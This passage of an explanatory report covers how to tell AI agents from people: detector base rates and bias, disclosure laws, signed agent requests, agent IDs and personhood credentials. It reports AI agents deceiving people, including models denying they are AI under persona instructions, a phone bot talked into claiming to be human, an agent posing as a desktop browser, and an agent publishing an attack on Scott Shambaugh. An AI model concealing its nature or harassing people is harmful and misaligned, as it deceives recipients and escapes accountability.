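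Newer detectors have the same base-rate problem. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested a classifier that mainly uses facts such as an account's age and number of followers. It caught 89% of bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots, but bots made up 43% of the data. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human accounts. With the same error rates, if only 2% of accounts were bots, only about 26% of flagged accounts would be bots.

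### Who gets flagged

A test with a low average error rate can still be wrong about one group every time. If 1% of people schedule all their messages and a regularity test flags all of them and nobody else, its false positive rate is only 1%, but those people will fail every time, including on a second regularity test. Accounts shared by several colleagues are also hard to classify, because the labels "human" and "bot" may not fit them. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) make this point about institutional and partly automated accounts in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*.

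In *A study on Accessibility of Google ReCAPTCHA Systems*, Gaggi (2022) tested two Google reCAPTCHA systems on 479 people, 194 of whom had visual impairments. In version 2, visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", and the system examines their behaviour and gives some of them a puzzle. On one page, participants with visual impairments failed an average of 0.31 times, compared with 0.12 for the others. Gaggi attributes the difference to the system favouring mouse users, since many blind people navigate by keyboard.

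Version 3 scores visitors in the background without a puzzle. More than 99% of participants passed, with no clear difference between the groups. Behavioural detection therefore does not have to discriminate against disabled people, although the study did not test whether version 3 stopped bots.

A wrong flag can also do more harm to disabled users. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, describes people who rely on audio puzzles being told that their computer "may be sending automated queries" and getting no puzzle they could solve. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) cites a survey in which screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs the most problematic item on the web.

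Some newer designs build such errors into their rules. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) classifies users as bots if they paste an answer or if their keystroke timing varies by less than 20 milliseconds. The researchers tested it against two simple scripts, one that pasted and one that typed at a fixed speed. These rules would also reject a person who pastes an answer and could accept an agent that types with random delays.

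### Thresholds and labels

A threshold reflects the people and software in the data used to set it. A rule that flags replies sent within a minute might work for email, but it would flag most replies in the Korean chat logs.

Hays and colleagues found the same problem across Twitter datasets. In one widely used collection, a single yes/no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether an account had used the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from a study of natural disasters. They also trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets at a time and tested them on the tenth. In six cases, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The three best results came from datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

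Bots driven by language models can make older detectors even less reliable. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on a newer collection of such bots. Four conventional classifiers scored between 23% and 36% on a measure that averages performance on bots and people. The paper's method, which uses summaries of each account's posts and is trained to ignore differences between datasets, scored 94%. Detectors can work on new data if they are designed to, but this test used only one new collection.

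Random labelling mistakes usually lower a detector's measured accuracy, but mistakes that come from relying on the same signal as the detector can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 accounts post at regular intervals, of which 60 are agents and 40 are people who schedule their posts. If researchers label all 100 as agents because their timing is regular, a test that flags regular timing will seem to be right every time, although 40 of its 100 flags are wrong.

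Hays and colleagues examined several datasets, including one whose creators identified bots partly by suspicious retweet timing. The best classifier for that dataset uses the time between retweets, so its high accuracy may partly measure agreement with the labellers. People who label accounts also tend to think an account is a bot when they disagree with it.

Researchers sometimes discard accounts that labellers disagree on, which makes the test easier. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against removing uncertain cases from test data and choosing a threshold on the same data used to report accuracy. It reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and finds at least three methodological pitfalls in each.

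### The cost of a mistake

How certain someone should be that a sender is an agent depends on what they plan to do. If *p* is the probability that the sender is an agent, *B* the benefit of acting against an agent and *H* the harm of acting against a person, acting is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*). The ratios of harm to benefit in the table are illustrative.

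| Response | *H* / *B* | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly delay a message | 0.25 | 20% | 12 |
| Send it to a spam folder | 9 | 90% | 441 |
| Ban the account | 99 | 99% | 4,851 |
| Accuse the sender publicly | 999 | 99.9% | 48,951 |

The test in the opening example has a ratio of 18, which would justify only the delay. A spam filter can get the remaining evidence it needs from the content and the sending server, and the recipient can recover a message that was filtered by mistake. A ban can cut someone off from their contacts or income, though an appeal limits the harm. A public accusation is hard to withdraw once others have repeated it.

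The responses also require different evidence. A limit on automated sending needs evidence of automation, while an accusation that someone ordered an agent to harass a person needs evidence that they directed it. *Detecting Shadow AI* makes a similar point about workplaces, where the issue is whether a tool is authorised, which behaviour cannot establish. It also notes that a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes to handle, but a detector that keeps interrupting innocent employees will lose their trust within a day.

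Some measures don't require telling agents from people. W3C describes limits on how much a new account can do, set above what people normally need, so they restrain a fast agent but rarely affect a person.

### The privacy cost

Longer records make timing tests more accurate, but to collect them a platform has to monitor everyone. If agents run 2% of accounts, 49 of every 50 records describe a person. Months of timestamps reveal when that person sleeps and may also reveal a new job, an illness or a weekly day of religious rest.

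Timing can also help identify people. In *Analyzing user-event data using score-based likelihood ratios with marked point processes*, Galbraith and Smyth used seven days of computer activity from 28 people to judge whether two streams of events came from the same person. They found that their scores distinguished well between same-person and different-person pairs. A similar method might link an anonymous account to a named one without anyone reading a message. Base rates matter here too, because a method that wrongly matched 1% of pairs would produce about 10,000 false matches if it compared one account with a million others.

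Records of typing and pointer movement can expose a disability, for example by suggesting that someone uses a screen reader. W3C notes that disabled people are generally reluctant to disclose this online.

People who protect their privacy can look more suspicious. According to W3C, private browsing or blocked cookies can make reCAPTCHA version 2 present a puzzle. Gaggi found that being logged in to a Google account helped people pass.

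A platform can reduce these risks by keeping only a summary, such as the length of an account's longest daily pause, and deleting the timestamps. But someone who appeals a ban may then have no detailed record to show that the test was wrong.

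## Laws and company rules that require disclosure

Disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI wrote a message or is taking part in a conversation. If every agent did this, nobody would need to infer it from timing. Several governments now require disclosure in some situations, but most of their laws are better suited to chatbots that customers visit than to agents that write to strangers.

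### The EU's AI Act

The broadest duty is in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", according to the current wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. It also does not apply to most systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

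A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Someone who uses the system is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The operator of an agent is often only a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. A company that sells an email agent must build in the notice, even though its customers decide what the agent is for.

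The Act does not use the word "agent". Conventus Law reports that the European Commission considered adding the concept through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, but decided against it. The Commission instead covered agents in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain that an agent managing someone's correspondence must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. One of the guidelines' examples is an email with an AI label at the top.

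Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will contact. In that case, the guidelines tell them to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. It must also disclose this when someone asks or seems confused about what it is. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark that only software can read.

Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, so naming the person behind the agent goes further than the article requires. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore argue that it had complied if its agents disclosed that they were AI but did not name their operators.

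The guidelines exclude out-of-office emails and other simple rule-based replies, so most scripts need no disclosure. They also exclude messages that an AI drafted and a person properly reviewed and sent. This exclusion does not apply if the operator could have read an agent's emails but did not. When an AI and a person send messages from the same account, the duty to disclose covers only the AI's messages.

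An unlabelled, AI-written email may therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether someone reviewed it before it went out, which the recipient usually has no way to know.

The guidelines limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a help-desk chatbot does not. An email that merely sounds like AI would probably not qualify either, because many people send AI-drafted text under their own names.

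The Digital Omnibus left the deadline for Article 50(1) unchanged and gave extra time only for Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Source code needs no such mark, so a coding agent can contribute unmarked code to a software project, but it must still disclose that it is an AI when it discusses the code with the project's maintainers.

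### California's 2019 bot law

California's law has been in force since July 2019 and is much narrower. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
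- aims to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is safe from liability under this section.

These conditions exclude most of the agents that have attracted attention. Neither MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh nor the AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike promoted a product or candidate. The iLands agent that offered Jay a $20 report was trying to make a sale, but it disclosed that it was an AI. An operator who never considered whether recipients would mistake the agent for a person may also lack the required intent.

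The law may also fail to cover accounts that a person and an agent both use. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). If the owner writes a third of an account's messages, the account may not count as a bot, even when an agent wrote the message in dispute.

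California's bot law gives deceived recipients no right to sue. Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might use the state's unfair competition law instead. The bot law also places no duty on online platforms.

A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the limits on purpose and intent and required every bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked what it was. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025) records that a committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, and it did not become law.

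*Bots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, concedes that bad actors probably would not disclose, but argues that disclosure by everyone else would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Disclosure could also make people less careful, because those who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled message comes from a person.

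### Newer state laws

Later laws drop the need to prove intent and ask whether a reasonable person would be misled, but each covers only certain relationships.

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), it applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in California. The agent that befriended people on WhatsApp for a week behaved much like a companion chatbot. But the victim of a romance scam has not signed up for a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the law would treat them as a user.

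Two more acts, signed in September 2026, amend SB 243. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the main additions as age verification, risk assessments and independent audits, all intended to protect children.

California's governor also signed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, on September 28, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present such a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The law also covers service to prospective customers, so it could apply to some AI sales agents at these companies. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026.

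Maine's law, in effect since September 2025, covers businesses of any size. The Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* defines a chatbot as software that simulates human conversation in text or sound. The definition does not depend on how the software works. CompliancePoint, in *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, interprets it as covering even pre-recorded messages, so a script that the EU's rule doesn't cover could still violate Maine's. But the law protects only consumers in trade and commerce, so it does not seem to apply to an agent that writes to a philosopher about his paper without selling anything.

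Other states require the notice at different times. Under amendments Utah passed in 2025, a business generally has to disclose its use of generative AI only when a consumer clearly asks, although licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

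The penalties differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Law | Penalty | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small companies) | National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office |
| California, companion chatbots | At least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees | Users who suffer harm |
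| California, customer service chatbots | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one | Public prosecutors |
| Maine | Up to $1,000 | The state attorney general; consumers who lose money or property can also sue |

Two of the laws in the table let a deceived person sue without waiting for an official to act. One covers companion chatbots (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*, 2025). The other is Maine's, where a violation breaches the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to FindLaw's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025). That act lets consumers sue if they lose money or property as a result. In the EU, anyone may complain to a national authority, which then decides whether to act.

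China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of services that imitate a person in conversation to label the output conspicuously if the public might otherwise be confused. As in the EU, the duty falls on the provider.

### Rules that companies set

An AI company can influence operators whom no disclosure law covers, because it trains the model they use. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes how Claude should behave. Under this constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when an operator has given it a different persona. The agent that signed itself "Tenner" described the same rule to Schneier.

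This rule protects only people who ask. An agent could follow it and still send a hundred emails without mentioning that it is an AI, as long as no recipient asked. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid creating false impressions, which should discourage it from signing as an invented person. Deployed agents may not comply reliably. In the romance-scam study, models from 2024 and 2025 denied being AI every time they had instructions to keep up a human persona.

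The 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers by contract, required businesses to have outward-facing agents disclose that they were AI at the start of each session. Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks the policy, which is quicker than a fine, but it first has to discover the violation. An operator can also avoid the policy by running another developer's model on their own computer.

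Instructions to disclose can fail even when the operator wants them to work. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410, WIRED tested a Bland AI phone bot in 2024. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim it was human.

GitHub's terms of service ban bots from registering their own accounts, but allow "machine accounts" if a person sets up the account, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. This may let GitHub contact the operator, but it does not identify the operator to other users. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

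Most large social media companies have policies against bots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but enforcement is incomplete. Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and still estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake. The committee also cites a study in which researchers easily created accounts run by models like those behind ChatGPT, and the platforms did not detect or remove them.

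### Whether agents disclose, and what it costs them

The AI Agent Index, the best survey of agents' default behaviour, found that most agents did not disclose that they were AI. It covers products from 2025, before the EU's disclosure duty applied, so it cannot show whether providers have since complied. Operators can often add a disclosure themselves.

Published anecdotes look more favourable, but they provide almost no evidence of how many agents disclose what they are. The agents that wrote to Schneier, Shevlin and Jay all disclosed that they were agents, but people are much more likely to write about an agent's email if they know an agent sent it. Emails from agents that passed as people would be missing from such accounts.

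Operators of AI agents can have a strong reason not to disclose that the agents are AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told what it was, but telling them before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79%.

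Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same sales script. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but EU law requires that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, which rules out late disclosure.

The experiment tested sales calls with 2010s technology, so the figure may not apply to emails from current agents. People may be more used to AI now, but many still prefer a person. In a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. A company ran the survey, and its respondents were thinking about customer support, where a bad answer wastes their time.

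A label may work differently on an unsolicited email, because recipients can find it interesting that an AI wrote to them. Shevlin replied to the agent that wrote to him, and Schneier published the emails he received. That interest will probably fade as such emails become common. For someone who gets dozens a week, as Jeff Sebo did, a label mainly makes them faster to delete.

If disclosure reduces replies, a voluntary rule puts honest operators at a disadvantage. A charity that labels its agent's emails may hear from fewer donors, while a scammer whose agent claims to be human loses no replies. A law that applied to both would remove this disadvantage only if someone enforced it against the scammer.

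### An anonymous operator and a stranger abroad

Suppose a pseudonymous hobbyist in California builds an AI agent from open-source agent software and a commercial AI model. The agent finds a historian in Lyon, reads her articles and emails her several questions without mentioning that it is an AI.

California's bot law does not apply, because the historian is not in California and the email concerns neither a sale nor a vote. The state's companion and customer service laws do not apply either. That leaves the AI Act, which could bind the company that made the model, the developers of the agent software and the hobbyist.

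The model company is probably not responsible, because Article 50 covers AI systems and the Commission's guidelines only encourage the makers of the underlying models to help with disclosure. If the company had sold a finished email agent built on its own model, it would clearly have been the provider.

The software developers' position is less certain. Releasing an AI system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 50, but the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. Developers whose software does nothing until the user connects a model could argue that it is only a component. Regulators might reply that people download it specifically to run an agent.

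If the hobbyist is only a deployer, they have no duty under Article 50(1). But someone who assembles an agent and puts it into service might be its provider, and providers can be individuals. The Act's exclusion for personal, non-professional use would not exempt a provider, because it removes only deployers' duties.

The hobbyist would still have two defences. First, a provider is someone who acts under their own name or trademark, and it is debatable whether a pseudonym counts. Second, the Act covers providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output, but the guidelines say that "incidental, unforeseeable" use should not be enough on its own. The hobbyist could argue that they did not choose the historian, but an email to France is hard to call unforeseeable when the agent can email anyone in the world.

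Even if the hobbyist had broken the law, the historian would have trouble finding out who they were. She has an email address and a message. The email service may have sign-up details, and the model company may have payment records and logs of the agent's actions, but neither has to give them to her. She could complain to the French authorities, but they would need help from companies in the United States to identify the sender. The maximum fine is €15 million, but fines must be proportionate, and one polite email about history is unlikely to justify a cross-border investigation.

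Shevlin had even less protection under these laws. He works in Britain, which is outside the EU. The student whose agent wrote to him was at Stanford, but California's bot law protects only people in California.

The historian would also need a reason to complain. The violation is a missing disclosure, so an agent's unlabelled email looks the same as a lawful one that a person drafted with a chatbot. Even a long answer arriving 20 seconds after her reply would not prove that an agent sent it. The authorities would need the operator's records to establish a violation.

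Disclosure rules are much easier to enforce for a bank's customer service chatbot than for a hobbyist's agent that emails strangers. The bank's name is on the website, and an inspector can open a chat and check whether the notice appears. An inspector can't arrange to receive an email from the hobbyist's agent, because the agent chooses whom to contact.

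## Agent identification, and whether it can replace detection

A disclosure label is only text, so an agent can leave it out and a person can fake it. Identification uses technical means to verify which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. An agent can sign its requests with a cryptographic key, or carry an identifier that links it to its operator. A service can also ask people to prove that they are human.

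### Signed requests

Browsers and bots name themselves to websites in a line of text called the User-Agent string, which any program can copy. Some companies also publish the internet addresses their agents use. But agents often run on rented cloud servers, and an address may not show who is renting the server.

Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to each request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which a working group of the IETF is developing into a standard. The exchange has five steps:

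1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a few facts, including the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The agent sends the request together with the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the address of the public key.
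4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy to that agent, which may be to admit it, slow it down or block it.

A program that copies another agent's name fails at the fourth step because it lacks the private key. But if a signature covers only the name of the site, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it anywhere on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The signature also doesn't have to cover the body of the request, which is where an agent submitting a contact form usually puts its message. A valid signature may therefore not protect the message unless the agent's software adds a further check.

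A valid signature proves that someone with the company's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new web address. *Proof-of-Agentness* adds that a script can use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature does not show that an AI model was involved.

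The privacy risk is low if the key belongs to a company. Meunier and Major warn against giving individuals their own keys, because websites could use them to track people. But a company's key does not show which customer gave the agent its task.

Cloudflare began recognising "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Since July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the company has put them in the same category as other verified bots and labelled each one by who can direct it. A "direct" bot has a single operator, while an "intermediary" can be used by many people. Cloudflare points out that a website may trust an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. The company is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, which would make agents more accountable but reduce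 their users' privacy.

ChatGPT runs a browser on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI signs the browser's requests. Four companies that protect or host websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) check these signatures automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. At launch, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so the agent that websites could reliably identify had few ways to harm them.

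Most agents were much harder to identify in 2025. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a list of addresses, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The standard is also still changing. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* specifies an older format for one part of the signed request than the September 2026 draft requires, so an agent that followed the draft exactly would fail Cloudflare's check.

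### Identifiers that lead to an operator

A signature that identifies only a company with a million customers doesn't show which customer is operating the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, its own ID. Instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID could link to safety documentation, past incidents and any agents that the instance created or that created it.

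In one of the paper's examples, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents to phone victims. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police use these records to contact the companies running the sub-agents and trace the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers acknowledge that the police might also find the scammer through internet addresses, so in this case the IDs may only save time.

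An ID is useful only if the recipient can verify that it is unaltered, came from its stated issuer and belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but a genuine ID can still contain wrong information, and people can lend their IDs to others. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID, and Chan and colleagues leave the details of how these people would get IDs to later work.

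Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, discuss linking an agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for it. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which identifies the driver only through a registry. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the operator's name and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

Someone would still have to collect and protect those names. A leak could expose operators, and the risk of exposure could discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use an ID to single out a valuable agent and try to manipulate it.

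A certificate attached to an ID is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The same paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

General-purpose IDs remain mostly proposals. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how companies might identify the agents on their own systems and what information an agent's identity should include. The project it proposed would examine how to trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated authority to it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.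 In October, NIST was still publishing principles for agent identity systems, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

In August, the US government had no common system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

*AICID* (2026) describes one of a few narrower schemes, a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record names the agent, its model and a linked human operator. The minimum record includes no cryptographic key, so on its own it would not stop one agent from using another's registry number.

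Payment companies have a stronger reason to know who is responsible for an agent, because someone has to pay for its purchases. According to Akamai, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates a shopping agent and gives the merchant the customer's identity and payment details, which is much more than the merchant would learn about the customer from a signature alone.

### Proof that a sender is human

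Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential. The holder can then prove cryptographically to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot track the holder by comparing records.

World, a project that scans people's irises to prevent them from enrolling twice, had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Businesses more often use ordinary identity checks, which reveal far more about a person. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which connect investors with specialists, are adding ID verification and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

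A personhood credential proves that a real person obtained it, but not that this person wrote a particular message. The holder can give it to an agent or sell it. But each person gets only one, so a website can limit how many accounts anyone opens. An operator who wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand people willing to lend their credentials.

Privacy depends mainly on enrolment, because the issuer needs some way to recognise people who have already enrolled, such as a passport or a body scan, even if websites never see that information. People who lack documents or do not want to be scanned may be unable to get a credential.

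### What works for email

None of these systems currently shows an email recipient whether an agent wrote to them. Web Bot Auth works only for web requests. An agent that writes email through a webmail page could sign its requests to the webmail provider, but the email would not include the signature.

Most email already carries a signature, called DKIM, which lets the receiving server verify which domain takes responsibility for the message. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) uses DKIM as a model for signed agent requests on the web. But DKIM identifies the domain, so an email from a Gmail account carries the same kind of signature whether a person or an agent wrote it.

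A platform could make DKIM more informative by giving all its agents addresses at a dedicated domain, such as agents.example.com. Recipients could then verify that an email came from the platform's agents, and mail programs could label or filter them. This would need no new technology, but it would cover only platforms that chose to do it.

An email could also carry an agent's ID or a proof of personhood as a signed attachment, but senders and mail programs would first have to agree on a format. For now, a philosopher who gets an unlabelled email about his paper has only its wording, timing and sending domain to judge whether an agent sent it.

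### Bots posing as agents, and an agent posing as a person

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two cases from autumn 2026 that show what happens when websites rely on the name a visitor gives. The data were collected by Cequence, a company that sells bot protection.

During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from real agents across five industries that week. The bots were trying stolen usernames and passwords. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed, and no genuine shopping agent would behave this way.

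A signature could have exposed these bots sooner. If the real agent signs all its requests, a site can reject any unsigned request that uses the agent's name.

The other case involved a telephone company. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the company's website. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to accounts, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

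A browser update exposed this traffic. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of the suspicious traffic rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. People update their browsers at different times, whereas one operator can update thousands of cloud browsers at once.

A signature check would not have revealed this agent, because it never identified itself as an agent. It also seems to have been doing what customers wanted. The company classified more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and let the traffic continue under observation.

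### Why an honest agent might hide

An agent that gives its real name can lose access to websites. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 of the most popular sites under different names, using the same software and internet address. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of sites refused the request and another 5% returned a different page.

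| Name the visitor gave | Share of sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox browser | 0.5% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Known AI agents and crawlers | 18–28% |

These requests did not come from ChatGPT, so some sites may have been right to reject them as forgeries. The researchers therefore also had a real agent, Anthropic's page fetcher, request a sample of pages from the company's published addresses. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give an unverified copy using the same name. The sites could check the fetcher's address, so this result supports verifiable identity in general but does not test signatures.

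Verification gave the real agent access to most of the blocked pages, but almost a quarter remained closed to it. Operators often cannot tell in advance which sites will refuse an agent, because 88% of the refusals did not appear in the public file where sites list their rules for bots.

Site owners may have good reasons to keep agents out, but an agent can try to get in by identifying itself as an ordinary browser such as Firefox. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that Cloudflare planned to block bots acting for users by default from September 15, 2026. If sites apply such defaults to agents that identify themselves but fail to recognise those that don't, they give agents an incentive to hide what they are.

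### Limiting actions instead of finding agents

Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, argues that organisations should stop depending on detection. Under the approach he recommends to public services and businesses in *Know Your Agent* (2026), an agent that identifies itself shows who operates it and what its user has allowed it to do. The organisation checks both before acting and keeps a record.

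The approach also covers agents that do not identify themselves. For any action with serious consequences, the organisation applies safeguards that make sense whether a person or an agent is asking. It might cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm again, send a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. It treats a successful login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person is at the keyboard.

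A bank that asks for confirmation before a large transfer avoids the main weakness of detection, because it does not have to decide whether an agent, a thief or the customer requested the transfer. A 5% false positive rate matters less when the response is a text message that every customer gets anyway.

The approach depends on the confirmation reaching a person. The agent on the telephone company's website completed multi-factor authentication, although Pogorelec does not say whether its users helped. An agent that can read its user's email and text messages could approve its own requests. Sending the confirmation to a separate device that the agent cannot control would be safer.

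Limits on actions also do little when the harm comes from the number or content of messages. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection was an ordinary request from a real resident, so there was no reason to block any single one. He accepts that his approach will not solve this kind of problem.

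It also would not have prevented the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The damage came from a blog post, and websites don't normally ask for confirmation when someone publishes one.

### Making operators answer for their agents

After the attack, Shambaugh used The Shamblog to call for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce them. He argued that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame. An operator has a reputation to lose, whereas an agent that anyone can copy, edit or delete does not.

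If operators were liable for whatever their agents published, it could also matter less whether the operator ordered the attack, which the agent's activity could not establish. A victim would need to find the operator but not prove whose idea the attack was. A court might still treat a deliberate attack more severely than a careless one.

A registry would have helped most with an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who says they wanted the agent to fix scientific software. Someone with that aim might well have registered it, but an operator planning harassment would not. Shambaugh also notes that many people already run open models on their own computers.

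The comparison with licence plates is weaker here. Anyone can see that a car has no plate, but an agent without a signature looks like a person, because people do not sign their requests either. Meunier and Major likewise write of Web Bot Auth that a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", including whether it is automated.

A rule that requires agents to identify themselves still needs a way to find those that don't. Wang and colleagues note that some browsing agents run on home computers and send their traffic through home internet connections, and that voluntary identification fails when agents do not take part. Complaints, leaked records or a whistleblower at the company can also expose violators. But someone has to suspect a particular sender before an investigator can ask for records, and timing is one source of suspicion.

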